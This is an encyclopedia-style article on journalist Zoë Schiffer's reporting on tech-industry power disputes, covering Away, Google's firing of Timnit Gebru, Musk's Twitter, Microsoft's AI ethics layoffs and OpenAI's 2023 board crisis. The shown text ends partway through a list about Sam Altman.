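# Zoë Schiffer's reporting on OpenAI and power in the tech industry

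## Career, and reporting on worker dissent at The Verge

Zoë Schiffer is an American technology journalist who runs business and industry coverage at Wired. Much of her reporting covers disputes between employees and executives at technology companies over working conditions, what staff may say in public, and the risks of artificial intelligence. Before she covered the industry, she was a content manager at a start-up and then wrote interface text at Uber, according to Ahmed (2021), in *Schiffer departs The Verge for NBC tech investigations team*. After freelancing, she joined The Verge, a technology news site, in 2019. She left for NBC News in November 2021, and in January 2022 The Verge announced that she would return as a senior reporter on labor and workplace organizing.

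Later in 2022 Schiffer became managing editor of Platformer, a newsletter on technology companies that Casey Newton, a former Verge writer, had founded two years earlier. The two had already reported on Twitter together. In a 2023 anniversary post, Newton listed her arrival first among four reasons the free edition had grown from just under 75,000 subscribers to 155,355 in a year. *Extremely Hardcore*, her book on Elon Musk's Twitter, came out in February 2024. On October 31 of that year, Wired named her director of business and industry in a staff memo, reproduced in *Wired hires Schiffer as director of business and industry* (Roush, 2024). She started in January 2025, when she was already cohosting the magazine's podcast, Uncanny Valley. She still holds the post in 2026. In April, Wired's executive editor told staff that a new senior editor on the business desk would report to her, according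 to *Wired hires editors from Business Insider, Bloomberg* (Roush, 2026).

### How leak-based reporting works

Large technology companies rarely let employees speak to the press, so reporters who cover them depend on people who break the rules. An unhappy employee passes on a memo, a recording of a staff meeting or screenshots from Slack, the workplace chat program. The reporter looks for other people who saw the same material, agrees with each source on how much to reveal about them, and asks the company for comment before publishing. The reporter then includes the company's reply in the article or notes that it did not respond.

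Outlets differ in how much of this they explain to readers. Platformer promises on its *About* page to name sources whenever possible, and otherwise to describe their roles as specifically as it can. Under its *Ethics policy*, the newsletter protects sources who ask for anonymity if it believes their information serves the public interest.

If the outlet prints a document in full, readers can judge the wording for themselves, and a company that confirms a memo or apologizes for its contents removes most of the doubt about whether it is authentic. But readers cannot find out who the unnamed employees are, how many of their colleagues would have disagreed with them, or what came before and after a message shown in a screenshot. On those points, they have to rely on the track records of the reporter and the outlet.

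Schiffer's first widely noticed investigation, published in December 2019, reported allegations of a toxic workplace at Away, a luggage start-up. Hinchliffe (2019) led Fortune's newsletter with the story the next morning. Bernoff explained in *After bullying and a weak apology, Away CEO goes away* that the company had given up internal email and ran everything on Slack. When the chief executive, Steph Korey, berated staff there, many colleagues could watch, and former employees had screenshots. According to Newser, Korey called someone "brain dead" in one message. After the story ran, managers told staff not to share it or even "like" comments about it. That instruction also leaked, and The Verge reported it in *Here's the leaked memo in which Away tells employees not to fave* (2019).

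Frommer (2019) was not persuaded. In *Away, 'toxic culture' stories, and Slack*, he pointed out that the story relied mostly on anecdotes from anonymous and pseudonymous former employees, and he thought that many ambitious chief executives could have written the same messages. This is a fair objection to the word "toxic", which screenshots cannot prove, but it does not cast doubt on the messages themselves.

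Four days after publication, Away announced that Korey would step down as chief executive and stay on as executive chairman. Total Retail reported that her replacement was Stuart Haselden, chief operating officer of the clothing company Lululemon. Away insisted that it had already been looking for a successor. That is plausible, since few companies could recruit such a person in four days, and the article probably hastened the change more than it caused it. Korey returned as co-chief executive in January 2020.

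### Google's ethical AI team

A year later the same kind of conflict broke out in AI research, at Google. It involved a responsible AI team, a group of employees who work to find and reduce harms from their company's AI products. Such a team might measure whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups of people than about others, document what data a model learned from and what uses suit it, or advise product managers before a launch. Some teams also publish research. Microsoft's ethics and society team, another example, worked mainly with product designers. These teams are in a weak position because their findings can embarrass the company or slow it down, and the executives who would have to answer for that also control the team's publications and its members' jobs.

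Google's Ethical AI team existed largely because one researcher, Margaret Mitchell, had pushed for it. Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog* quotes Alex Hanna, a member of the team, as saying, "This team wasn't started because Google was feeling particularly magnanimous." Timnit Gebru arrived in 2018 and led the team with Mitchell. She was a leading figure in the field, whose landmark study showed that facial recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women as much as 35 percent of the time but worked almost perfectly on white men.

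Relations between Gebru and Google were poor well before the final dispute. She told MIT Technology Review (2020) that when she was about to become a manager, her boss had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew she could get fired for things. According to The Verge's *Google's ethical AI researchers complained of harassment long before Timnit Gebru's firing*, which summarizes Bloomberg's reporting, she and another researcher, Katherine Heller, told superiors soon after Gebru joined that a colleague had been accused of sexual harassment at another organization.

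Gebru's break with Google came over a paper she had written with four Google colleagues and several outsiders about the risks of large language models. These systems learn from huge libraries of text and, as Fortune (2020) noted, help to run search engines and digital assistants. In November 2020 Google managers told her to retract the paper. She spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, WIRED (2021) later reported, and sent it to Megan Kacholia, the executive handling the matter. Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she would either withdraw the paper or remove Google's name from it. The next day Gebru emailed Kacholia terms on which she would stay. She also emailed an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's AI research group, and their allies.

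Google ended Gebru's employment on December 2. Gebru announced her dismissal on Twitter, and Newton, then running Platformer alone, was the first to publish the mailing-list email, as the Columbia Journalism Review noted. Schiffer did not break the story. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* also included the full reply that Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, had sent to staff, so readers can compare what each side wrote.

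Gebru wrote that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before she began it, and had sent it to more than 30 researchers for feedback. Her manager's manager then ordered her, in a meeting scheduled at a few hours' notice, to retract the paper within about a week. She could not find out who had objected, and her manager was allowed only to read her the criticisms from a confidential document. She urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, since nobody in charge was accountable for the results, and to think about applying pressure from outside the company.

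Dean described an ordinary review that had gone wrong. He wrote that Gebru and her co-authors had shared the paper one day before its deadline, though Google required two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. The reviewers found that it ignored newer research on making large models more energy-efficient and less biased. Gebru then demanded, among other things, the names of everyone consulted, and wrote that if Google refused, she would leave and "work on an end date". Dean wrote that Google accepted her resignation.

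Both accounts of the review could be true, since a paper can circulate informally for two months and still reach the official reviewers a day before it is due. Authors usually address objections like those stated by adding references, so an order to retract the paper looks severe. It isn't clear from either email whether commercial worries lay behind the order.

The documents favor Gebru's account of the dismissal. She did raise the possibility of leaving, but with an end date still to be worked out rather than immediately. By her account, Google brought the date forward because parts of her mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason for firing someone. Dean did not mention this reason in his message to staff, although he did complain about the email.

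By the morning of December 4, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter supporting Gebru, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. MIT Technology Review's *I started crying* reported that over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed by December 15. Support probably grew partly because, on the day of Gebru's exit, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces labor law, had accused Google of illegally dismissing the organizers of two earlier staff protests. Many people linked the two events, according to Fortune (2020).

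Google locked Mitchell out of her corporate email in January 2021 and fired her in February. She had used an automated script to search her own messages for evidence that Google had discriminated against Gebru. In Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies, and had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data out of the company. Mitchell broke the news of her firing on Twitter, writing "I'm fired." Axios was the first to report another development that day, that Google had finished its internal inquiry into Gebru's exit. The company announced policy changes, including a link between executive pay and diversity efforts, but did not publish the findings. Mitchell's purpose and Google's accusations are compatible, and without the findings nobody outside the company could judge whether firing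 her was proportionate.

### The harassment of Gebru

In March 2021, Schiffer covered the aftermath in The Verge's *Timnit Gebru was fired from Google — then the harassers arrived*, which described a campaign against Gebru on Twitter and by email. The article focused on two men. Pedro Domingos, an emeritus professor of computer science at the University of Washington, repeated Dean's position that Gebru had resigned and called her supporters "deranged activists". Michael Lissack, who had exposed fraud on Wall Street in the 1990s and later pleaded guilty to harassing executives at his former firm, tweeted roughly 2,000 times in 17 days, mostly about the controversy. He also told Hanna by email that she was "next". Anonymous accounts told Gebru, who is Black, to "go back to Africa".

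The evidence here is easier to check than in the Away story, because most of it consists of public posts and the main people involved spoke under their own names. Schiffer also tested some of their claims. A Google spokesperson confirmed that two accounts whose owners said they worked at Google did not belong to employees. George Washington University could not verify a research position listed on Lissack's résumé. The Daily Dot separately documented Domingos's posts about Gebru.

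Schiffer reported both men's views. Domingos, who grew up in Portugal as it emerged from dictatorship, told her that whoever gets to declare which speech is harmful can install a tyranny. Lissack maintained that the paper was advocacy presented as science, though he conceded that Twitter had led him in directions he might not have wanted to go.

Gebru suspected that the anonymous accounts were fakes made to harass her, but nobody established who ran them. Schiffer also reported Gebru's view that Dean was partly responsible, because he had stayed silent for months while people tagged him in the attacks. On March 1 Dean wrote that neither he nor Google had any connection to Lissack, and that he had asked Lissack to stop contacting people who did not want to hear from him. Near the end of the article, Schiffer gives her own opinion, calling it "perhaps telling" that Lissack, who compared his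 treatment to the Salem witch trials, cast himself as the persecuted woman instead of the judge.

### GitHub and Apple

Leaks sometimes got results, most clearly at GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code. On January 6, 2021, as a mob stormed the US Capitol, a Jewish employee in Washington warned colleagues on Slack that "Nazis are about". A coworker objected to the language, human resources reprimanded the employee, and two days later GitHub fired him. Business Insider reported the story first, as Gizmodo acknowledged, and Schiffer posted screenshots of the exchange on January 15. The Verge published angry internal messages, including one from a worker who called management's explanation "deeply unsatisfying".

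GitHub hired an outside law firm to investigate. Within days its chief executive told staff that the company had made significant mistakes, and the company offered the man his job back. The head of human resources resigned. This is all public because GitHub's chief operating officer apologized in a company blog post, which The Forward's *GitHub issues apology for firing of Jewish worker* quoted. The leaks were only part of the pressure on GitHub, since many employees had already protested internally.

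Apple conceded much less. In June 2021 its chief executive, Tim Cook, told staff to work from the office at least three days a week by September. The BBC's *Apple employees rally against office working plan* reported that employees responded with a letter, obtained by The Verge, saying the policy had already forced some colleagues to quit. They felt "not just unheard, but at times actively ignored", and asked for a survey and a formal choice of remote or flexible work, according to iMore's *Apple employees blast return-to-office plans in leaked internal letter*. Apple postponed the return several times but kept the rule. Staff began coming back in April 2022, under a plan to make three days a week compulsory from May 23. A group called Apple Together then wrote a second open letter. TechRadar's *Apple employees rise up against return to office orders* put the group at about 250 people in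 a workforce of about 165,000. In mid-May Apple delayed the three-day requirement again because Covid cases were rising, and it took effect in September.

One of those who left was Ian Goodfellow, Apple's director of machine learning. Schiffer broke the news on Twitter in May 2022, and Fortune (2022) picked up the story. In a note to staff, Goodfellow wrote that more flexibility would have been the best policy for his team.

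## Elon Musk's Twitter: the Platformer reports and the book Extremely Hardcore

Elon Musk completed his $44 billion purchase of Twitter in October 2022, and for months afterwards Schiffer and Newton reported for Platformer on what was happening inside the company. They relied on leaks, as Schiffer had at The Verge. Many Twitter employees expected to lose their jobs whatever they did, which probably made them more willing to talk.

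### Trust and safety, and the cuts

Trust and safety staff write and enforce a platform's rules on abuse, fraud and harmful content. At Twitter they removed child sexual exploitation material and disinformation, and stopped people from impersonating public figures. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported that Twitter, like other big social media firms, relied heavily on contractors to track hate and other harmful content.

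The staff also try to predict how people will misuse a new feature. In November 2022 Musk was about to give Twitter's blue "verified" badge to anyone who paid for a Twitter Blue subscription. Until then, the badge had marked accounts whose identity the company had checked. Platformer's *Elon only trusts Elon* quotes a seven-page list of recommendations that the trust and safety team circulated on November 1. The team gave its highest risk rating to scammers buying the badge to gain reach and to people impersonating world leaders, advertisers and election officials. It also warned that Twitter had no automated way to remove badges, although about 400,000 accounts already had a badge.

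Esther Crawford, a product director close to Musk, seemed sympathetic but declined to do anything that would delay the launch, according to Platformer's sources. Twitter began selling badges on November 9 and stopped the next day. By then a "verified" account posing as the drug company Eli Lilly had announced that insulin was free. Twitter took six hours to remove the tweet, and Eli Lilly paused its advertising. The evidence for this episode is unusually good because the team wrote its warning before the launch and the hoaxes happened in public.

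Musk had already laid off about half of Twitter's employees on November 4. That round took only 15 percent of the trust and safety team, according to The Verge's *Twitter reportedly cut thousands of contractors without warning*. On November 12 Newton was the first to report that Twitter was also dismissing contractors, and by the next day Platformer put the number at about 4,400 out of roughly 5,500. Axios' *Elon Musk culls Twitter contractors after mass employee layoffs* (2022) confirmed the cuts through its own sources, but not the number. Platformer did not know how many of the 4,400 were moderators, since the group also included recruiters, marketers and advertising salespeople.

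Contractors got no notice. Some learned from the reporters' tweets and then found they could no longer log in. One manager wrote on Slack that a contractor had lost access "in the middle of making critical changes to our child safety workflows". In WIRED's *Twitter's Moderation System Is in Tatters* (2022), disinformation researchers said nobody at the company answered their reports any more. GroupM, the world's largest buyer of advertising space, told clients that Twitter was now a high-risk place to advertise. It cited the departures of senior security and trust and safety staff, according to a message from a Twitter manager.

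This shows that outsiders who depended on the team noticed its absence within days, though it doesn't measure how much more abuse users saw. In March 2023 Platformer reported that Twitter was cutting moderation again and relying more on automated systems. The overall scale of the cuts is not in dispute, since Musk himself told the BBC in April 2023 that the workforce had shrunk from just under 8,000 to about 1,500.

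### The return of banned accounts

On the day before Thanksgiving in 2022, Musk asked Twitter users to vote on a "general amnesty" for suspended accounts, excluding those that had broken the law or sent egregious spam. Banares (2022) reported in *Elon Musk promises to reinstate suspended accounts* that about 72 percent voted yes and that Musk promised to start reinstatements the following week. A month earlier, he had promised that a new content moderation council would meet before he made such decisions, but the council never appeared.

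Employees learned of the amnesty from Musk's tweets and had to guess what he meant by "egregious". Platformer's *Why some tech CEOs are rooting for Musk* reported that they had begun to restore about 62,000 accounts with more than 10,000 followers each. One had over 5 million followers and 75 had over 1 million. Staff called the project "the Big Bang". It was politically risky, and also technically risky because Twitter had to rebuild each account's follower and following lists while engineers were leaving.

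Musk had announced the amnesty himself, but Platformer reported its size, 62,000 accounts. It did not cite a document for the figure and could not find out whose accounts they were. Inquirer's *Conspiracy theorists back after Twitter amnesty*, a later story from the news agency AFP, cites one expert's estimate that Twitter had restored over 27,000 accounts once suspended for falsehoods, harassment and similar offenses. Among them were a conspiracy theorist who urged Americans to burn voting machines and a retired general who had called for a coup. The two figures are hard to compare, because Platformer described work that had only started and the expert estimated how many accounts were back. The amnesty restored thousands of accounts, but it is unclear whether Twitter restored all 62,000.

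### The reach of Musk's own posts

Musk disputed Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* more fiercely than any of its other reports. During the Super Bowl in February 2023, he and President Joe Biden both tweeted support for the Philadelphia Eagles. Biden's tweet got nearly 29 million impressions. Musk's got about 9.1 million, and he deleted it. Drawing on interviews and internal documents, Schiffer and Newton reported that at 2:36 on Monday morning Musk's cousin James asked Twitter's engineers for urgent help with "an issue with engagement across the platform". About 80 people worked on the problem. Musk's deputies had told the engineering team that they would all lose their jobs if they did not fix it.

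Twitter's software built the "For You" feed in steps, which Platformer's *The secret list of Twitter VIPs getting boosted over everyone else* later set out:

- It gathered thousands of candidate tweets, some from accounts the user followed and some from accounts it predicted the user would like.
- It filtered out repeats, tweets from blocked accounts and tweets that broke the rules.
- It gave each remaining tweet a score, and about 50 tweets made it into the feed.

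According to Schiffer and Newton, the engineers raised the score of Musk's tweets by a factor of 1,000 and exempted him from rules that stop any one account from flooding the feed. By Tuesday they had lowered the factor but not removed it.

Musk had some basis for suspecting that something was wrong. Some engineers estimated that his tweets were appearing only about half as often as they should have. They also suggested another possible reason for his low reach, that a large number of people had blocked or muted him.

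On February 17 Musk called the article "bogus", blamed an unnamed employee who was leaving for Google, and said that Twitter would take legal action against him. *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a 'disgruntled employee'* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Schiffer and Newton each replied that this was "completely false" and stood by their reporting. Musk also argued that his likes and views over the previous six months, relative to his number of followers, showed no boost, and that a bug had briefly given replies the same prominence as ordinary tweets.

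Neither argument weakens the report much. Engineers who boost an account because its numbers have fallen may only bring them back to normal, so six months of ordinary figures would be weak evidence against a boost. Platformer itself had described Musk's numbers that Tuesday as at the high end of his recent average. The bug could explain why people saw so many of his replies, but not why his original posts dominated their feeds too.

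Better evidence came from researchers who were studying Twitter's ranking at the time for other reasons. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023) compared the top ten tweets in participants' algorithmic feeds with the top ten in chronological order. Musk's tweets appeared 1,387 times in the algorithmic feeds and 151 times in the chronological ones, a difference of 1,236. The account with the next largest difference gained 144. An algorithm that rewards popular posts would favor a celebrity anyway, and the comparison can't separate that effect from special treatment. But Biden's official account, which is also very popular, gained only 89. Twitter very likely gave Musk's posts special treatment, although the factor of 1,000 still depends on Platformer's sources.

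In March 2023 Platformer reported that Twitter had also favored about 35 prominent users, including the basketball player LeBron James, the conservative commentator Ben Shapiro and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. An engineer had first listed them to see how changes to the ranking system affected them. Twitter then exempted them from some of the limits on how often their tweets could appear, but did not give them the boost it gave Musk's tweets. When Gizmodo asked how the company had chosen them, Twitter replied with a poop emoji.

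Days later Musk published parts of the recommendation code. Robison (2023) wrote that many internet companies guard such code like state secrets. The code included a label for tweets by Musk, and Twitter engineers said they used the label only to collect statistics. Platformer's sources had predicted that the release would settle little, because Musk would choose which parts to show and could still change the final scores.

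Questions about the reach of Musk's posts returned during the 2024 presidential campaign. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, and Mark Andrejevic found that views of Musk's posts rose 138 percent after he endorsed Donald Trump on July 13, far more than views of other prominent political accounts' posts. Trump had survived an assassination attempt that day, so some of the jump surely came from real interest.

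### The accounts of rival companies

Another report in March 2023 alleged that Twitter was hiding its competitors' tweets. Techdirt's *Elon Musk Still Loves 'Shadow Banning' Those He Doesn't Like* quotes Platformer as reporting that internal documents listed at least 19 accounts belonging to TikTok, three to Snap and two to Instagram. Since December, Twitter had stopped recommending these accounts' tweets to anyone who did not already follow them. Platformer also checked the claim against public data, which showed that engagement with TikTok's main US account dropped sharply in January.

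Musk had already been open about the motive. In December 2022 Twitter briefly banned links to rival social networks, and he defended the ban by promising "no more relentless free advertising of competitors", as Fortune (2023) reported. He dropped the ban after an outcry, but if Platformer was right, Twitter kept a hidden rule in place.

Outside tests later found the company doing something similar. In September 2023, The Markup (2023) timed links that passed through X's own link shortener, comparing 20 suspect websites with a random control group, and found that X was still slowing links to competitors. Social Media Today reported that Musk had confirmed restrictions on such links. Slowing links is different from hiding accounts, so this supports Platformer's reporting on the company's intentions more than the details of its list.

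### Extremely Hardcore

The title of Schiffer's book comes from a November 2022 email in which Musk told the remaining employees to commit to an "extremely hardcore" Twitter, with long hours at high intensity, or leave. Schiffer drew on interviews with more than 60 employees, internal documents, and public court filings and congressional testimony.

The book acknowledges that Twitter had problems before Musk bought it. The company had lost money in most years since its founding. Its former head of security, Peiter Zatko, told the Senate in September 2022 that executives had misled regulators and the public about serious weaknesses. In August 2022, Schiffer and Newton reported in The Verge that an internal team had found Twitter could not reliably detect child sexual exploitation material at scale. A new owner therefore had good reasons to change a lot.

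Schiffer's main argument is about the effects of one man owning a service that so many people use. Twitter had been a public company with a board and shareholders who could object. Under Musk, nobody inside could overrule him, and an employee who told him something unwelcome might be fired, as happened to a principal engineer who suggested that public interest in him was declining. His power also affected users, who saw more of his posts or fewer of his rivals' without being told why. In February 2023, Schiffer said on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork that Musk's main concern was not Twitter's losses but that "his popularity seems to be declining". The overnight work on his Super Bowl tweet is good evidence for this judgment about his motives, but he plainly cared about costs as well.

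*Extremely Hardcore*'s reliance on employees' accounts is a weakness, because people who have just lost their jobs, or fear that they will, have reason to remember the old company fondly and judge the new boss harshly. They also see little of what the owner discusses with investors and lenders. Kurt Wagner's *Battle for the Bird* and Kate Conger and Ryan Mac's *Character Limit*, both also published in 2024, help fill the gaps. Wagner's book gives much more space to Twitter under its co-founder Jack Dorsey.

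### Did Twitter need those employees?

Musk's admirers answered this reporting by saying that he fired most of the staff and the site kept running. Platformer took that argument seriously as early as November 2022, when it reported that many executives resented their employees' demands and envied Musk for firing his critics. It quoted the analyst Ben Thompson, who thought that if Twitter could manage with a third of its workforce, investors would start asking how many people other technology companies needed.

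Twitter kept running, despite predictions that it would collapse within weeks, but it ran worse for a while. It had been getting slower since it closed a data center in December 2022, according to measurements by the start-up Singlepane that Platformer's *New cracks emerge in Elon Musk's Twitter* checked with current engineers. On March 6, 2023, links and images stopped working across the site, in at least the sixth prominent outage of the year. Platformer's *How a single engineer brought down Twitter on Monday* reported that Twitter had assigned only one site reliability engineer to its project to end free access to its data, and that engineer made a faulty change. The company had fewer than 550 full-time engineers left.

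Twitter fixed this outage within hours. Musk blamed "extremely brittle" code that he had inherited, and some employees agreed. The code and the loss of staff probably both contributed, since old, tangled code is most dangerous when the people who understood it have gone. Platformer did not count the outages in the same months of earlier years, so it is hard to tell how much less reliable the site had become.

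The defense therefore mostly holds for engineering, but it applies much less to the moderators, policy staff and advertising managers, whose job was not to keep the site online. Twitter told investors that its revenue in December 2022 was down 40 percent, and in March 2023 Musk gave employees stock at a valuation of $20 billion, less than half of what he had paid. The cuts were not the only cause of these declines. Advertisers also objected to Musk's conduct and to the chaos over badges.

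### X, xAI and the severance suits

By the time Musk renamed Twitter to X in July 2023, AI was shaping his decisions about it. A published excerpt from the book covers the limits Twitter set that month on how many posts people could read each day, initially 600 for most accounts. Musk said that AI companies, among others, were copying so much of the site's text that it was slowing down for everyone. This was plausible, since developers of language models want that kind of text, but a social network that stops people from reading also loses advertising. Musk was starting his own AI company, xAI, which would use posts on X for its chatbot, Grok.

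In November 2023 Platformer reported that X employees were being asked to work on xAI. The two companies had different investors at the time, so X may have been paying for work that benefited xAI's investors instead of its own. Musk said that X's investors would own a quarter of xAI. The issue mattered much less after March 2025, when xAI bought X in a deal that valued X at $33 billion after debt. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and now owns X as a result.

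Former employees spent years trying to get paid. Ortutay and O'Brien (2022) reported in *Elon Musk defends Twitter layoffs* that employees filed the first lawsuit almost at once, alleging that Twitter had not given the notice federal law requires. A later suit sought $500 million in severance for about 6,000 people. A judge dismissed it in 2024, but in August 2025, while the employees were appealing, Musk and X reached a tentative settlement with them. Two months later, Musk and X also settled a $128 million claim by four former executives, including Parag Agrawal, the chief executive Musk fired on the day he took over. Neither side disclosed the terms.

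## Platformer on AI companies in 2023: Microsoft's ethics team and OpenAI's board crisis

While Schiffer and Newton were covering Musk's Twitter, they also received leaks from inside the companies racing to sell AI products. OpenAI had set off the race by releasing its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. Microsoft, which had invested $11 billion in OpenAI, was adding OpenAI's models to its Bing search engine and office software. It told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would add $2 billion in annual revenue.

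### Microsoft's ethics and society team

In March 2023, Schiffer and Newton reported in Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* that Microsoft had eliminated its ethics and society team during a round of 10,000 layoffs. The Office of Responsible AI wrote Microsoft's rules and principles for AI, and the ethics and society team showed designers how to apply them to particular products. The team also wrote rules where none existed and invented a role-playing game, Judgment Call, to help designers imagine how a product might hurt people.

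Microsoft's ethics team had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. A reorganization in October 2022 left about seven. On March 6, 2023, managers told the remaining members on a video call, described as a "business critical update", that the team would no longer exist.

Platformer had a recording of a meeting after the October reorganization at which John Montgomery, a corporate vice president for AI, explained the change. He said the pressure from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's newest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". That was why he was moving much of the team elsewhere. An employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery answered.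 He added that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, because its work would move into the product teams, but five months later the team no longer existed.

The recording is strong evidence of Microsoft's reasons in October, because the executive responsible explained them to the people affected. It is weaker evidence of the company's reasons in March, when Microsoft was cutting jobs of every kind and may have wanted to save money as much as time.

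Schiffer and Newton also obtained a memo the team wrote in 2022 about Bing Image Creator, which uses OpenAI's DALL-E system to make pictures from written prompts. In tests, prompts with just an artist's name and a medium such as "painting" produced images "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". The team warned that this could hurt artists and bring Microsoft bad publicity. It also objected to OpenAI's new terms of service, which gave users full ownership of the images they made, even if an image closely copied someone else's work.

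The memo's proposed safeguards included blocking prompts that named living artists and building a marketplace that offered an artist's own work to anyone who searched for their name. Employees said Microsoft did neither before it launched the tool in a handful of countries that October. Microsoft said it had modified the tool before launch to address concerns in the memo. These statements could both be true if Microsoft made other changes, but Platformer did not report what the company changed.

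Microsoft replied mainly that it still had its Office of Responsible AI, and that over six years it had added people in that office and on product teams who were accountable for applying its principles. It gave a similar statement to Meyer (2023) for *Microsoft's A.I. ethics layoffs send a worrying signal*, adding that the office now did more, including reviewing sensitive uses. Platformer counted three groups still working on responsible AI. But Microsoft had barely begun this work six years earlier, so almost any program would have grown since then. Microsoft gave no figures in either statement and didn't say whether the number of people had risen or fallen in the past year.

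The article therefore proves that Microsoft dissolved a central team, and that an executive had earlier said the team shrank because of pressure to ship, but not that Microsoft's products became more harmful, which nobody could have known a week later. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, told Meyer that Microsoft had spread ethical principles throughout the company, but that this was "probably not long-term stable" without a central team. Her worry is reasonable, since an ethics specialist inside a product team usually works for the manager who wants to launch the product.

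Microsoft still has a large responsible AI program. In September 2026 it announced in *Responsible AI in 2026* that it had rewritten its internal standard and trained thousands of engineers and product managers on topics such as the security of AI agents. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* also describes a central process for checking products before release. Both documents are the company's own accounts.

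### OpenAI's board and the five days

Microsoft's employees had no way to overrule executives who wanted to move faster. OpenAI had, on paper, a group of people who could.

The founders set up OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit because they thought no single for-profit company should control an AI far more capable than people. They aimed to raise $1 billion. Four years later, they had learned that training large language models would cost much more, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit to take investors' money.

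This gave the nonprofit's directors unusual power. Shareholders can normally remove directors who ruin the value of their shares, but a nonprofit has no owners. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in court that a nonprofit's directors owe their loyalty to its mission and that choosing and judging the chief executive is one of their most important duties, Piedmont Exedra reported. OpenAI's directors could dismiss its chief executive without asking Microsoft or any other investor. Under the company's charter, they could also halt its work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do.

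In November 2023, OpenAI's board had six directors. Three ran the company: Sam Altman, the chief executive, Greg Brockman, the president, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, an entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher. Toner and McCauley had both worked in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and was an early funder of research into AI's long-term risks. Three other directors had left that year, so the outsiders needed only one executive's vote for a majority.

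Sutskever joined them. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that the four signed a document dismissing Altman on November 16. They announced it the next day, a Friday, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Brockman quit in protest. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she was soon trying to bring Altman back, and on Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them.

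By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to leave. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who had apologized that morning for his part in the firing, signed too. On Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return.

### What Platformer argued and reported

Newton wrote Platformer's two main articles about the crisis, both in the first person, while Schiffer was the newsletter's managing editor. He published the first, *OpenAI's alignment problem*, on the Monday, before anyone knew how the dispute would end. He had interviewed Altman for the Hard Fork podcast two days before the firing.

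Newton argued that the board had botched its job but had a point. He thought its worst mistake was its silence. Sutskever suggested to staff that the firing had to do with making sure AGI would benefit humanity. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, then said it had nothing to do with safety, finances or wrongdoing, and blamed a breakdown in communication. Shear also ruled out a specific disagreement about safety. With no clear charge against him, Altman became the hero of the story. Newton thought the directors had a duty to look after OpenAI as an institution as well as its mission, and that they had "failed entirely" in this.

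He took their worries seriously, however. OpenAI had begun as a research project that was never supposed to compete on speed, but it kept releasing products to stay ahead of rivals. Altman was meanwhile working on Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that scans people's eyeballs, and raising money for a venture fund and a company to make AI chips. Newton thought the conflict of interest was obvious, because a chip company could speed up the technology that the nonprofit was supposed to develop cautiously. But he believed the board might have found a way to deal with the conflict without firing Altman.

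A week later, Newton published more reporting in Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn't over just yet*. Reuters had reported that several researchers wrote to the board about a discovery that might threaten humanity, and other coverage concerned Q*, a model that could solve basic math problems. Newton reported that the board never received any letter about Q*, or the anonymous letter Musk shared on X that accused Altman and Brockman of deceit.

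He also reported that, before the firing, the board had talked to Bret Taylor about becoming a director. Taylor, a former Twitter chairman and former co-chief executive of Salesforce, joined the new board with Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman's side had first demanded that every director resign. By holding out, the old board kept D'Angelo in his seat, won a say in choosing new members and got a promise of an independent investigation. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back.

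### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much more became public because Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, sued Altman and the company for abandoning its charitable purpose. The case went to trial in 2026. KTVU's *Live updates* reported that an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims. Several people involved in Altman's firing had to explain themselves under oath, and most of them were also defending their own conduct. The court was not deciding whether the board had been right to fire him.

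Their testimony supports Newton's reporting on Q*. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley attributed the board's decision to lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, and did not mention a frightening discovery. But Newton missed a document that mattered far more, a written warning to the board about its chief executive rather than a model. *Videotaped Deposition of Ilya Sutskever* shows that Sutskever, a leading researcher, had sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo, at their request, accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying".

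Newton was right that the board had a real concern, though his article put more weight on Altman's side businesses than the directors later did. He mentioned only briefly the question of what Altman had told the board, and when. That turned out to be the main issue. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarizes reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, lists several examples:

- Altman told the board that a safety committee shared with Microsoft had approved three changes to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Toner later learned that it had approved only one.
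- He did not tell the board that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval.
- He personally owned OpenAI's $175 million start-up fund, which surprised the directors. He said he did not profit from it.

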